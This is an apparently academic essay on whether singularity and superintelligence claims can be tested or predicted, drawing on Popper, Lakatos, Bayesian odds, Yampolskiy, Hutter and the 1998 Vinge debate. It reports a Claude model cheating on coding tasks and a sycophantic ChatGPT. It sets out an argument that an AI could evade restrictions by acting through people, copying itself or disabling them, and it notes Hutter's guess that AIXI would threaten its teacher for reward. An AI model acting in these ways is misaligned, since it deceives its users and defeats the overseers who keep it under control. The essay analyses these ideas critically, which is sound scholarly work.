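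He is right about the logic. H1 and H2 share a deadline, so if progress continues unhampered until 2100, the same evidence will decide both, and the comparison with swans doesn't fit. But an equal burden of proof does not make two hypotheses equally probable, and his critics reasonably worried about where to stop considering unlikely scenarios. When asked whether H2 might deserve attention even at a small probability, Dubhashi answered that he also didn't consider the chance of a black hole at the CERN particle collider destroying the world. Someone replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider was safe, while nobody had done the same for AI. Someone also asked whether people must compute the probability of every crazy scenario before they may call something else more pressing. In a 2008 passage that Perone quotes on his blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued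 that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and gave the domed cities and jet packs of his childhood as examples.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the best answer to Häggström in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Barnett et al. say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they ask that the theory also make testable predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". Häggström's objection to vulgopopperians does not apply here, because Barnett et al. ask for some evidence rather than conclusive proof.

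The same complaint came up in the comments under his post. Dubhashi had said that talk of self-improving machines showed ignorance of the current state of AI, and Häggström answered that such arguments concern a future breakthrough, not today's methods. A commenter replied that recent progress in AI is then irrelevant to the question. An advocate who cites recent progress as evidence for his claim has to say what lack of progress would have been evidence against it.

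However, Barnett and colleagues contradict their own charge when they write that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. If they are right, the theory does make a prediction about earlier systems, and the prediction is failing. Their more serious accusation is that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to each piece of unwelcome evidence by saying that their theory was compatible with it all along.

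### When it is fair to rescue a hypothesis

Scientists also save theories from unwelcome evidence, and sometimes they are right to. A hypothesis rarely predicts anything by itself. It does so together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, starting conditions and everything else that might matter:

(H and A₁ and A₂ and ...) imply O

If O fails to appear, logic shows only that at least one item in the brackets is false, not which one.

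In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Some kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its calculated position. Mercury strayed too, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

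The philosopher Imre Lakatos based his account of science on such cases. A research programme has a "hard core" of central claims, which its supporters shield from refutation, and a "protective belt" of assumptions, which they revise when predictions fail. A revision is progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true. A programme whose revisions only explain away failures is degenerating. Lakatos set no time limit, so a degenerating programme may still recover, and its supporters cannot use his account to decide when to give up.

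*A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) states that falsification is necessary for scientific research, but it also counts Lakatos's account as part of the Popperian method. These positions are compatible only if the requirement applies to a research programme as it develops and not to every statement in it.

For the singularity, the hard core might be Good's intelligence explosion, with his date of 1978 in the protective belt. An advocate who only changes 1978 to 2045 has made a degenerating move. But if he argues that Good underestimated the computing power a mind needs, and uses his own estimate to predict how well a machine of a given size will perform next year, he has made a new prediction that could fail, and the revision may turn out to be progressive.

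Yudkowsky and Soares give up a different assumption, that a chatbot's friendly behaviour reveals its goals. They argue that friendly replies are weak evidence of those goals because developers train these systems to imitate people and seem friendly. This is sensible, but it is a legitimate defence of the theory only if it leads to new predictions, for example that the friendliness will break down in situations unlike the training. They list six kinds of incident that they say their theory of "alien drives" predicts, including a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and flattery are thoroughly human. It is hard to say which side such incidents favour, because neither side stated beforehand how likely they were.

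Critics can also test the supporting assumptions directly. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) argued that Bostrom's scenario assumes a machine could rapidly improve its ability to predict the world by modifying itself. He modelled a reasoning agent mathematically and concluded that there are important limits to how much self-modification alone can improve its predictions. An advocate can reply that a machine might also collect more data or acquire more hardware, but people can examine those further assumptions without waiting for a superintelligence.

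### Putting numbers on ignorance

Bayes' rule lets evidence count for or against a hypothesis without proving or refuting it. Suppose hypothesis H gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible outcomes, while its rival K gives 0.7 to the first and 0.3 to the second. An observation changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds of K to H = old odds × P(outcome | K) / P(outcome | H)

The first outcome multiplies the odds for K by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The second multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is the same as multiplying the odds for H by about 1.67.

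H expresses ignorance as a probability, so it can be tested against a rival view. Imagine 100 independent yes-or-no questions about the world after the transition, such as whether the leading machines will merge into one. An advocate of the event horizon thesis gives each a probability of 0.5. A rival picks an answer to each and gives it a probability of 0.7. If the rival gets 70 right, even odds become 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰, or about 3,700 to 1 in his favour. If he gets only 50 right, the odds are about 6,100 to 1 for the advocate. Somebody who says "I have no idea" and refuses to give probabilities provides no denominator for the formula, so no result can count for or against him.

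Someone who doesn't know what will happen can get different probabilities by listing the outcomes differently. An even split between the machines merging and staying separate gives merging a probability of 1/2, while an even split among merging, coexisting and fighting gives it 1/3. An advocate who wants to make his claim of ignorance testable has to fix the list before anyone knows the answer, because otherwise he could change it later to suit the result.

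The same method shows that evidence can count against a "some day" claim more than its logical form suggests. The LessWrong post *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* asked whether someone who expects a takeoff should start to lower their estimate for the next ten years after enough decades pass without one. A reply compared this to searching for something that may not exist, and mentioned the "hope function", which tracks a searcher's chances as one place after another turns out to be empty.

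Suppose someone assigns a 10 per cent probability to a takeoff in each of the next eight decades and 20 per cent to "never". After four decades without a takeoff, the probability that one will ever come has fallen from 80 per cent to 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent, while the probability for the next decade has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. After seven decades without one, both figures are 33 per cent. So this person can rightly grow more confident that a takeoff will come in the next decade and less confident that it will ever come.

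Eight decades is an arbitrary limit, but a similar result holds without one. The probabilities assigned to all future dates cannot add up to more than 1, so the probability left after a given date shrinks towards zero as that date gets later. Anyone who gives "never" some probability at the start must therefore come to favour it if nothing happens for long enough. They can avoid this only by refusing to assign probabilities to dates, or by reassigning them every time a decade passes. Forecasters who do commit to dates can also be scored for accuracy.

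These odds also explain the popular maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. If a claim starts at 1 to 1,000, the evidence has to favour it by more than 1,000 to 1 before the claim is more likely true than false. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the reasoning behind rival opinions on AI risk, attributes this premise to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, along with the premise that claims nobody can test are religious speculation. The two premises fit together poorly when applied to the same claim, because requiring strong evidence for a claim presupposes that evidence can bear on it.

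### What would surprise an advocate?

In 2007, Yudkowsky warned his readers about people who are never surprised by any data. *[SEQ RERUN] Beware the Unsurprised* summarises his post as saying that such people's model of the world may be "too vague to be contradicted". When LessWrong reran the post, a reader applied the warning to the singularity, asking whether anything could surprise a person who believes that an AI will "go FOOM" (forum slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence by self-improvement), or whether the singularity is always near.

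Another contributor suggested that the hypothesis predicts a singularity either within a few years of the first smarter-than-human AI or before some year, usually 2100, and that people should revise or reject it if that deadline passes without one. The contributor also counted two other findings as evidence against it: an AI of human or slightly greater intelligence that did not go on to improve itself drastically, or a discovery that AI is impossible in principle, for instance because no computer can reproduce what the brain does.

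The reader objected that the first condition was like saying that the world will end within a few years of the detection of an antimatter asteroid on course for Earth. He also suspected that the hypothesis was circular, because the contributor had listed among its assumptions that self-modifying machines could take off quickly. The contributor conceded that it would be circular if "singularity" simply meant an AI that quickly became superintelligent, but said that he meant a massive change to the world. When asked which concrete developments would make smarter-than-human AI possible, he named only a good enough understanding of the mind and enough computing power. He admitted that he didn't know enough to say more and asked others to fill the gaps.

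The contributor's answers are better than the reader acknowledged. A human-level machine that stays at human level is something specific to look for, and people could find it before any transition. It would count against the intelligence explosion in particular, which the asteroid comparison leaves out. The weak point is when the few years begin. Unless advocates agree in advance on which machine counts as smarter than a human, each of them can say that the period has not yet started. The contributor also spoke only for himself. He wrote that believers in a singularity disagree on the specifics, and he feared he had mangled all their views by trying to capture every one.

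### Precaution without a test

Some writers hold that a claim can justify precautions before anyone can test it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the possible impact is so high that even people who think a singularity very improbable should discuss the risk. Benthall rejects Bostrom's scenario but reports a similar view from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considers the mere possibility grave enough to take seriously. Eden warns against a "policy vacuum" if there is any truth in the concerns.

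The reasoning is that of insurance. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would cut the probability of a 10,000-unit disaster by a tenth, say from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If the probability of the disaster is p, the precaution is worth

p × 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000p

and it pays whenever p is above 0.001. Nobody has to prove that the disaster will happen, and nobody has to know p exactly.

A test may also be too dangerous to run. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that unless people are already confident that AI will not cause human extinction, they should not try to find out by experiment. Even indirect experiments tend to require building powerful AI. They therefore looked for theoretical models that could evaluate one argument for the danger, and took no side on whether it is sound. The argument runs in four steps:

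1. People will specify an AI's goals imperfectly.
2. A system with a wrong goal has reason to take the world apart for resources.
3. Taken to the extreme, this would kill everyone.
4. A powerful enough system could get round any restrictions, by acting through people, by building copies or tools, by disabling the restrictions, or in ways nobody foresaw.

A model that can test this argument must include parts of the world that the system can dismantle, an outcome that represents extinction, and at least one of the ways round restrictions. A simple game that mathematicians can solve leaves these things out, while a model that includes them may be too complicated for anyone to work out the best strategy. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the dynamics behind the risk, if it is real, may be invisible to current scientific methods. They would be equally invisible if the risk is not real, so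 the result supports neither side on whether the danger exists.

The LessWrong post *The Unfalsifiable Belief in Doomsday Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom lists so many routes to disaster that whenever a critic closes one, another opens. A commenter answered that aeroplanes can also fail in many ways, yet nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* makes the opposite complaint, that the case for the danger depends on many speculative assumptions all being true, and concludes that this case is a poor reason to fund a charity devoted to the danger. Both descriptions fit the argument above, which needs all of its first three steps but only one of the four ways round restrictions. Suppose each of those steps has a probability of 0.8 and each way round restrictions has a probability of 0.5, all independent. The whole argument then has a probability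 of 0.8³ × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 0.48. Closing one route lowers this only to about 0.45, but a critic who refutes any of the first three steps lowers it to zero.

Opponents of precaution reply that enormous stakes can be claimed for almost any fantasy, and that money and attention spent on one can't be spent on anything else. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (2020) reports that the US government's paper *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* similarly held that the singularity hypothesis should have little impact on current policy. Barnett and colleagues also call the case for doom a poor basis for public policy and think the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems. Precautions can also do harm. If delaying AI postponed a cure for a common disease, the calculation should include the people who died waiting.

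The insurance argument survives these replies only if its advocates have some estimate of p and some reason to think the precaution would lower it. Aviation engineers get both from test flights and crash records. The evidence about superintelligence is weaker, but advocates must still claim that they can infer something from it about what the machines would do. Someone who holds the strong event horizon claim cannot say this, because if nothing about the world after the transition is predictable, he has no grounds for thinking that a safety measure would make that world better rather than worse, however much is at stake.

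## How much can be said in advance about minds more capable than ours?

People who hold that nothing after superintelligence is predictable need a reason for it, since it doesn't follow from the definition of "singularity". LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* gives the usual reason, which is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, which you are not. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could foresee exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves himself.

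### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned this argument into a proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. He set out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if people know what the system ultimately wants. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

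1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

The second step of Yampolskiy's proof holds only if the person predicts quickly and without help. A chess enthusiast might take a year to work out each of Deep Blue's moves. Or, if a chess program uses no random numbers, he might run a second copy and read off its moves. Either way, he would predict every move and still lose badly in a tournament. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the man and his copy are together as good as the machine. But then the proof applies only to predictions people make in their heads, and engineers can use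 computers to test a system.

The proof also shows only that nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligence. It doesn't rule out predicting some of them, or predicting how things will turn out. A contradiction arises only if the person predicts all the decisions, or at least all the ones that matter. An amateur may guess nine out of ten of a grandmaster's moves, because many of them are obvious recaptures, and still lose because of the tenth. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and suggests as a rule of thumb that the predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence.

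He also cites two ideas from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem states that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility" is the idea that the only way to find out what some complex programs do is to run them. Neither rules out useful predictions. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially one that programmers wrote with a proof in mind. Yampolskiy himself reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found they could predict some irreducible processes when they considered only large-scale behaviour.

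Yampolskiy nonetheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make a completely safe AI impossible, but his proof doesn't establish this. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put a million names in alphabetical order without knowing which comparisons it will make. Similarly, we can know that every action open to a system has some property without knowing which action it will take. We may well be unable to prove anything so useful about a superintelligence, but showing that would take a separate argument.

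### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess players use the Elo system, which gives each player a rating and turns the difference between two ratings, D, into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score of the stronger player = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a gap of 800 rating points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. In a hundred games, that player can expect about 99 points, which means at least 98 wins.

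Suppose one chess player is much stronger than another, and an onlooker who plays worse than both has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves. His chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, yet he can name the winner with a probability of about 98 per cent. A wider gap in skill makes the moves harder for him to guess and the result easier. A smaller gap of 400 rating points gives the stronger player an expected score of only 0.91. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The engineers behind Deep Blue were in the onlooker's position, knowing that it would try to win but not what it would play next.

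To predict the outcome, an onlooker has to know what the player wants. Yudkowsky writes in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goal and expects him to be capable of reaching it. In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can still expect to arrive at the airport.

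When someone is wrong about an agent's goal, the agent's skill makes their prediction worse. If a friend is secretly driving a passenger to a surprise party, the friend's knowledge of the streets makes the passenger less likely to end up where he expected. A grandmaster who wants to let a child win will lose nearly every game, despite having a much higher rating. According to LessWrong, people can predict that a superintelligence will probably achieve its goals, even if they have no idea how, provided they can predict what those goals are.

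Contributors to Arbital, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, point out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't upset the board, because chess has fixed rules. A superintelligence in the world might have options that nobody has thought of. The contributors also consider a system that wins by means people would not understand even if they glimpsed them beforehand. They give two reasons to take this case seriously. The first is that human psychology is complicated, and the weaknesses people have already found in it were often surprising. The second is that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, though both consisted of human beings, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

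### The debate of 1998

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the claim. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then argued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In his replies, Vinge noted that people he had talked to before had mostly doubted that machines could ever equal humans, while this group mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable.

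Vinge had said that superhumans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, and that a creature that can think abstractly could understand a higher mind at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition was still that superhumans would be beyond our understanding. He also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because of an enormous amount of unconscious work.

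Hal Finney, another member of the list, accepted for the sake of argument that we would be like insects to our successors, but pointed out that insects predict people fairly well. He wrote that a butterfly's instincts contain a simple model of the world, which includes fleeing large animals. The model works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Fleas and cockroaches thrive around us without understanding anything about our politics. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict those aspects of superhuman behaviour that can be described at our level.

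This is a good answer to the claim that a lesser mind can foresee nothing, but it offers limited comfort. Moths steered by the night sky for millions of years, but this method fails near a street lamp. A moth could not have known which of its habits people would disrupt, and we might likewise not know which of our models a superintelligence would make unreliable.

Under this pressure, Vinge reduced his thesis to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought their remaining dispute was about timing. Most people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, he thought, but Vinge was suggesting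 that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Nine days later, Hanson gave up on keeping the debate to Vinge's concept, complaining that "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

Vinge's milder thesis is easier to believe but harder to test, because "less understandable" has no clear meaning until somebody says how to measure understanding. One possible measure is the accuracy of forecasts. People could compare forecasts made ten years before the transition with those made ten years before the spread of railways or electric power. If the forecasts about superintelligence were no less accurate, that would be evidence against the thesis.

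Bostrom had already pointed out in an email, *Re: Black Goo* (1997), that if the singularity is defined as the point past which prediction is meaningless, it depends on who is predicting, and when. If he found a meaningful prediction to make, no singularity would occur for him, even if progress accelerated immensely and computing power grew explosively. Michael Lorrey went further in the debate with Finney and colleagues, arguing that people who grow more intelligent will also see farther ahead, so the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" and nobody will ever reach it.

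Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" because the flexible human mind had coped with earlier technological horizons, while this change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted that someone who became superhuman would remain the same person. A child develops from a four-cell embryo, he wrote, but it seems odd to say that the embryo has merely moved past its horizon.

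### Predictions from values, competition and useful means

Several participants went beyond general arguments and made predictions. In the comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom argued that human beings will create the superintelligences, or perhaps become them, and so should be able to influence what they value. The superintelligences would then use their advanced technology to make the world conform to those values. Bostrom inferred that a fairly small number of hypotheses might cover the future, one for each value that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. In his account, each value defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible, and the world will probably settle into one of these attractors.

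This prediction depends on the builders giving the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. It is also less specific than it seems, because even if we knew that the machine wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, we might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would produce it.

Bostrom also proposed that if several independent superintelligences compete, economic reasoning should predict some of what they do. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, develops a version of this idea that does not depend on what the builders wanted. He imagines a society of software minds that share limited computing power. Those that set out to acquire resources will tend to get more of them and spread, while the others die out. Suppose, for example, that one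 mind in a hundred seeks resources above all else, and that the number of such minds doubles every month while the number of others stays constant. After a year, the resource-seekers will outnumber the others by about 41 to 1. An observer could predict this without knowing what the other 99 wanted at the start.

But the argument depends on competition. Hutter recognises that a single mind, or a single powerful government over many minds, could produce a different and more peaceful world, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents. A forecaster would also want to know how many superintelligences there will be before choosing between the two arguments. If one dominates, its values matter most and economic reasoning is of little use. If many compete, any value that takes resources to pursue is at risk, including whatever the builders cared about.

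Another argument is that some means are useful for almost any goal, an idea that writers on AI safety call "instrumental convergence". Arbital's contributors, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, imagine finding a giant alien machine. We might not know what it is for, but if we saw superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently between its parts. A machine that gathers and distributes energy so well probably serves some goal. By the same reasoning, we can expect a capable system to gather energy even if we don't know its goals.

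Yampolskiy's version of this idea is the boldest, and it is too strong. He writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. But a machine whose only goal is to switch itself off before midnight would gain little from more energy or intelligence. More resources would help with most goals that come to mind, but engineers choose goals rather than draw them at random, and they might choose modest ones.

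An adherent of the event horizon thesis can object that each of these predictions depends on an assumption that nobody can know to be true. Bostrom's attractors depend on the builders' values surviving, Hutter's resource-seekers on there being a contest, and instrumental convergence on the system having lasting goals that require resources. The objection is fair, but anyone who makes these predictions can state the assumption as a condition. The strong event horizon claim would then have to mean that we cannot know even whether a superintelligence will collect energy if it wants energy and nothing hinders it. I find that very hard to believe, though there is serious doubt about whether such conditions will hold.

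### Limits that hold whatever the machine wants

The objection about goals does not apply to predictions from physical and mathematical limits. Hutter uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a world with a ceiling on intelligence. A child who has learned the right strategy can be certain that no superintelligence will beat her within the rules, though she can't be certain of a draw, because it might choose to lose. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far more computation than anyone has. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, and that it is easy to design a game for which the accessible universe would be too small.

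In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 debate, called it "ridiculous" to claim that we can make no useful predictions. He proposed to begin by ruling things out. One of his examples was a 1982 theorem that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Two groups of researchers derived it from physics that had been familiar since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on a superintelligence before one exists, and without new physics. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success. Nielsen's examples led him to agree that some clear goals are unattainable.

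These predictions can still fail, because our physics may be wrong, as the argument about the tenth century suggests. There is a little independent evidence for the light-speed limit, since, as Arbital notes, it would be harder to explain why we have met no aliens if any civilisation could travel faster than light. Arbital also distinguishes between fields by how well people understand them. We know enough chemistry to be confident that even an arbitrarily clever agent will not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions, but we have no comparable knowledge of what one could talk people into.

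Limits also show only what will not happen. Bostrom, for example, predicts a wave of space colonization. Physics sets the wave's maximum speed, but the prediction that it will happen at all depends on an assumption about the machines' goals. Physics leaves open nearly everything that people would like to know about life after the transition, such as who will govern and whether anyone will have a job. Nielsen was not sure that anybody could say much about social and political institutions.

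### The explosion from outside and from inside

The earlier discussion of falsifiability relied on people or machines after the transition being able to check earlier claims about it. Hutter gives a reason to doubt that they could. He distinguishes "outsiders", ordinary biological humans watching at normal speed, from "insiders", software minds living in a simulated world.

Suppose the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. For a while the outsiders can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind all the time. Eventually their recorders can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse properties, such as temperature. They may no longer connect what they see with intelligence at all. Hutter supports this by noting that the insiders have good reasons to compress their data by removing every regularity that wastes space, and that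 data with no regularities left look exactly like random noise.

If the insiders instead convert more and more matter into computers, outsiders lose the competition for resources. They can flee, but the expansion may be so fast that they have nowhere left to go.

Insiders might notice even less. If extra computing power speeds up their thoughts and their surroundings by the same factor, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the power is used to add inhabitants instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. If so, the charge of unfalsifiability would fit it much better than it fits any of Vinge's claims.

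I think Hutter goes too far. By his own account, outsiders would see machines speed up, and perhaps become more intelligent, until they passed beyond human comprehension. Outsiders could therefore observe the beginning of the explosion, which is what most arrival claims are about. His claim that insiders would not notice the explosion also depends on everything speeding up together. He expects a real virtual society to contain faster and slower minds and says that his conclusion would survive this, but a slow mind that lost every contest to a faster neighbour would notice the difference. His argument is strongest for the late stages of the explosion. If someone claims that intelligence will grow without limit, perhaps neither insiders nor outsiders could confirm it.

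Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and describes a measure that runs from 0 to 1. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no real computer could run it. If humans were already close to the upper limit, outsiders could follow a slowed-down recording of the insiders' lives. He thinks this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

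Mathematicians can already study AIXI, so it provides another way to reason about minds more capable than ours. If competition pushes machines towards this ideal, what is true of AIXI should become roughly true of them. Hutter guesses that AIXI would listen to a teacher, and would also manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He says most such questions are still open. With this method, a forecaster can try to prove something definite, but the method assumes that reward-seeking machines compete with each other, so it has the same weakness as his argument from competition.

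### Markets and the weather

The computer scientist Nick Szabo made a different objection after Hanson's 1998 debate. He wrote that if a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, then the stock market is a never-ending rolling singularity, and so is most of the weather. Since futurists have a poor record anyway, Szabo asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

A reader of Szabo's blog answered that we can predict a good deal about both markets and weather. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, with occasional violent swings, and climate scientists argue about only a few degrees of warming. This is true, but it supports Szabo's argument as much as it weakens it. If "unpredictable" means that nothing can be foreseen, markets and weather don't qualify, and the arguments from goals and physical limits suggest that superintelligence doesn't either. If it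 only means that much is hard to foresee, all three qualify, and the word doesn't distinguish superintelligence from the other two.

An advocate might reply that a superintelligence would be unpredictable because, like a chess master, it would see things we miss. Weather forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow with time. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that the available data therefore limit any long-range forecast, and that even a superhuman intelligence might have only a limited advantage. The market, however, is partly like the chess master, because traders try to outguess one another. Once enough of them see that a share is cheap, their buying raises its price. We can't say what the price will be next month, but because we know that traders want money, we can predict that obvious bargains will not last.

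A message in a July 1998 email exchange, *Re: The Singularity*, draws another distinction, between being unable to predict the future and being unable to imagine it. People in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, but according to the message, Vinge's worry is that we will be unable even to imagine the possibilities. A weather forecaster who doesn't know whether it will rain or snow tomorrow can still imagine both. But ordinary history also produced things nobody had imagined, before there were any superhuman machines. People do sometimes imagine distant possibilities, and the same message observes that Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

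Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which argues for urgent action, emphasizes the size of the change. It reasons that superintelligent beings will have ideas and intentions we can't now conceive, and that we can be uncertain about these and still expect the results to be profound. That answers Szabo by treating unpredictability as a side effect of the change, but it also gives up the strong event horizon claim, since "the changes will be profound" is itself a prediction.

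Advocates who want unpredictability to mark the singularity need to say what happens at a particular time. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, an email from the same exchange, noted that predictions made at time A about a later time B get harder as the gap between them grows, whatever the two dates are. The claim that prediction becomes much harder across some special time S is much stronger. If it is true, a forecast made the day before S about the following week should do far worse than one-week forecasts made in other years. Szabo's markets have no such date, because their horizon moves forward with the calendar. A trader on Tuesday knows about as little of the week ahead as he did on Monday.

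## Does evidence from before the transition tell us anything about what follows?

Karl Popper argued that prediction fails in ordinary history too, without any special date at which the trouble begins. His target was historicism, the view that history obeys laws from which scholars can work out its later stages. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper had developed the book's main arguments by 1935 but later thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In a preface of 1957 he offered what he considered a refutation:

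1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, a science that would predict historical events as theoretical physics predicts physical ones.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

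Popper supported the second step by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If an engineer in 1850 had been able to say exactly how a transistor works, he would already have made the discovery.

Nobody can know a discovery in full before making it, but people can know something about it. In 1900 nobody knew the temperature at the South Pole, yet a geographer could safely predict that somebody would measure it within a few decades and find it far below freezing. Popper accepted that his argument against predicting future knowledge leaves other kinds of social prediction possible, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

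Popper's argument is not about superhuman machines, so it gives no reason to think that the transition will be harder to predict than the past. The transition might differ from the past in speed. Suppose that forecasts which depend on new knowledge usually go wrong after about fifty years of research. If machines did that much research in one year, such forecasts would go wrong within a year. But beliefs that can survive fifty years of research would survive that year too, and we can roughly identify them by checking which beliefs of fifty years ago have lasted. This works only if machines make the kinds of discoveries that people would eventually have made, and Vinge would say that they will make other kinds as well.

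Popper called a forecast a prophecy if it concerns an event that nobody can prevent, such as a typhoon, and a technological prediction if people can use it to get a result, such as a shelter that will withstand the typhoon. In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox put speculation about the singularity on the border between the two, because people regard the event both as a product of human ingenuity and as a reflection of permanent limits on human reason. After discussing the novels of Iain M. Banks and a story by Bruce Sterling, he concludes that imagining human life among superior AIs requires more scepticism about our understanding of history than even Popper allowed for.

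Fiction can show how hard such a life is to imagine, but it can't measure how well people predict. The claims that matter most to AI engineers, that a machine trained in a certain way will behave in a certain way, also resemble the advice about shelters. The dispute is over whether those claims still hold once the machine is more capable than its builders.

### Change without precedent

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history at Bielefeld University, has written about futures that people do not see as a continuation of the past. *History Begins in the Future* (Simon, 2018) contrasts them with the futures that Enlightenment philosophers described. Condorcet divided history into ten epochs, the last of which was the future progress of mankind. In this account, the first nine made sense as steps towards the tenth, and humanity remained the same subject throughout. Simon thinks that the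 singularity, like climate catastrophe and nuclear war, belongs to a newer category he calls "unprecedented change".

In the abstract of another article, *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity* (2018), he writes that the prospect of beings better than humans evokes historical understanding by promising a new era, but defies it by removing the human subject whose story history was. In an extract from his later book, published online, Simon (2020) adds that modern utopias were to be achieved gradually over a long time, whereas today's dystopias take the form of a sudden event.

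Simon is describing how people in Western societies now picture the future, though a reader could easily mistake this for an argument that past experience will be useless after the singularity. He says he is not suggesting that any of it will happen, and he uses the word "unprecedented" to describe how these visions are perceived. His evidence includes films such as *Her* and the public debate that followed Elon Musk's tweet about Bostrom's book. These are good evidence of what people imagine, but no evidence of what superintelligent machines would do.

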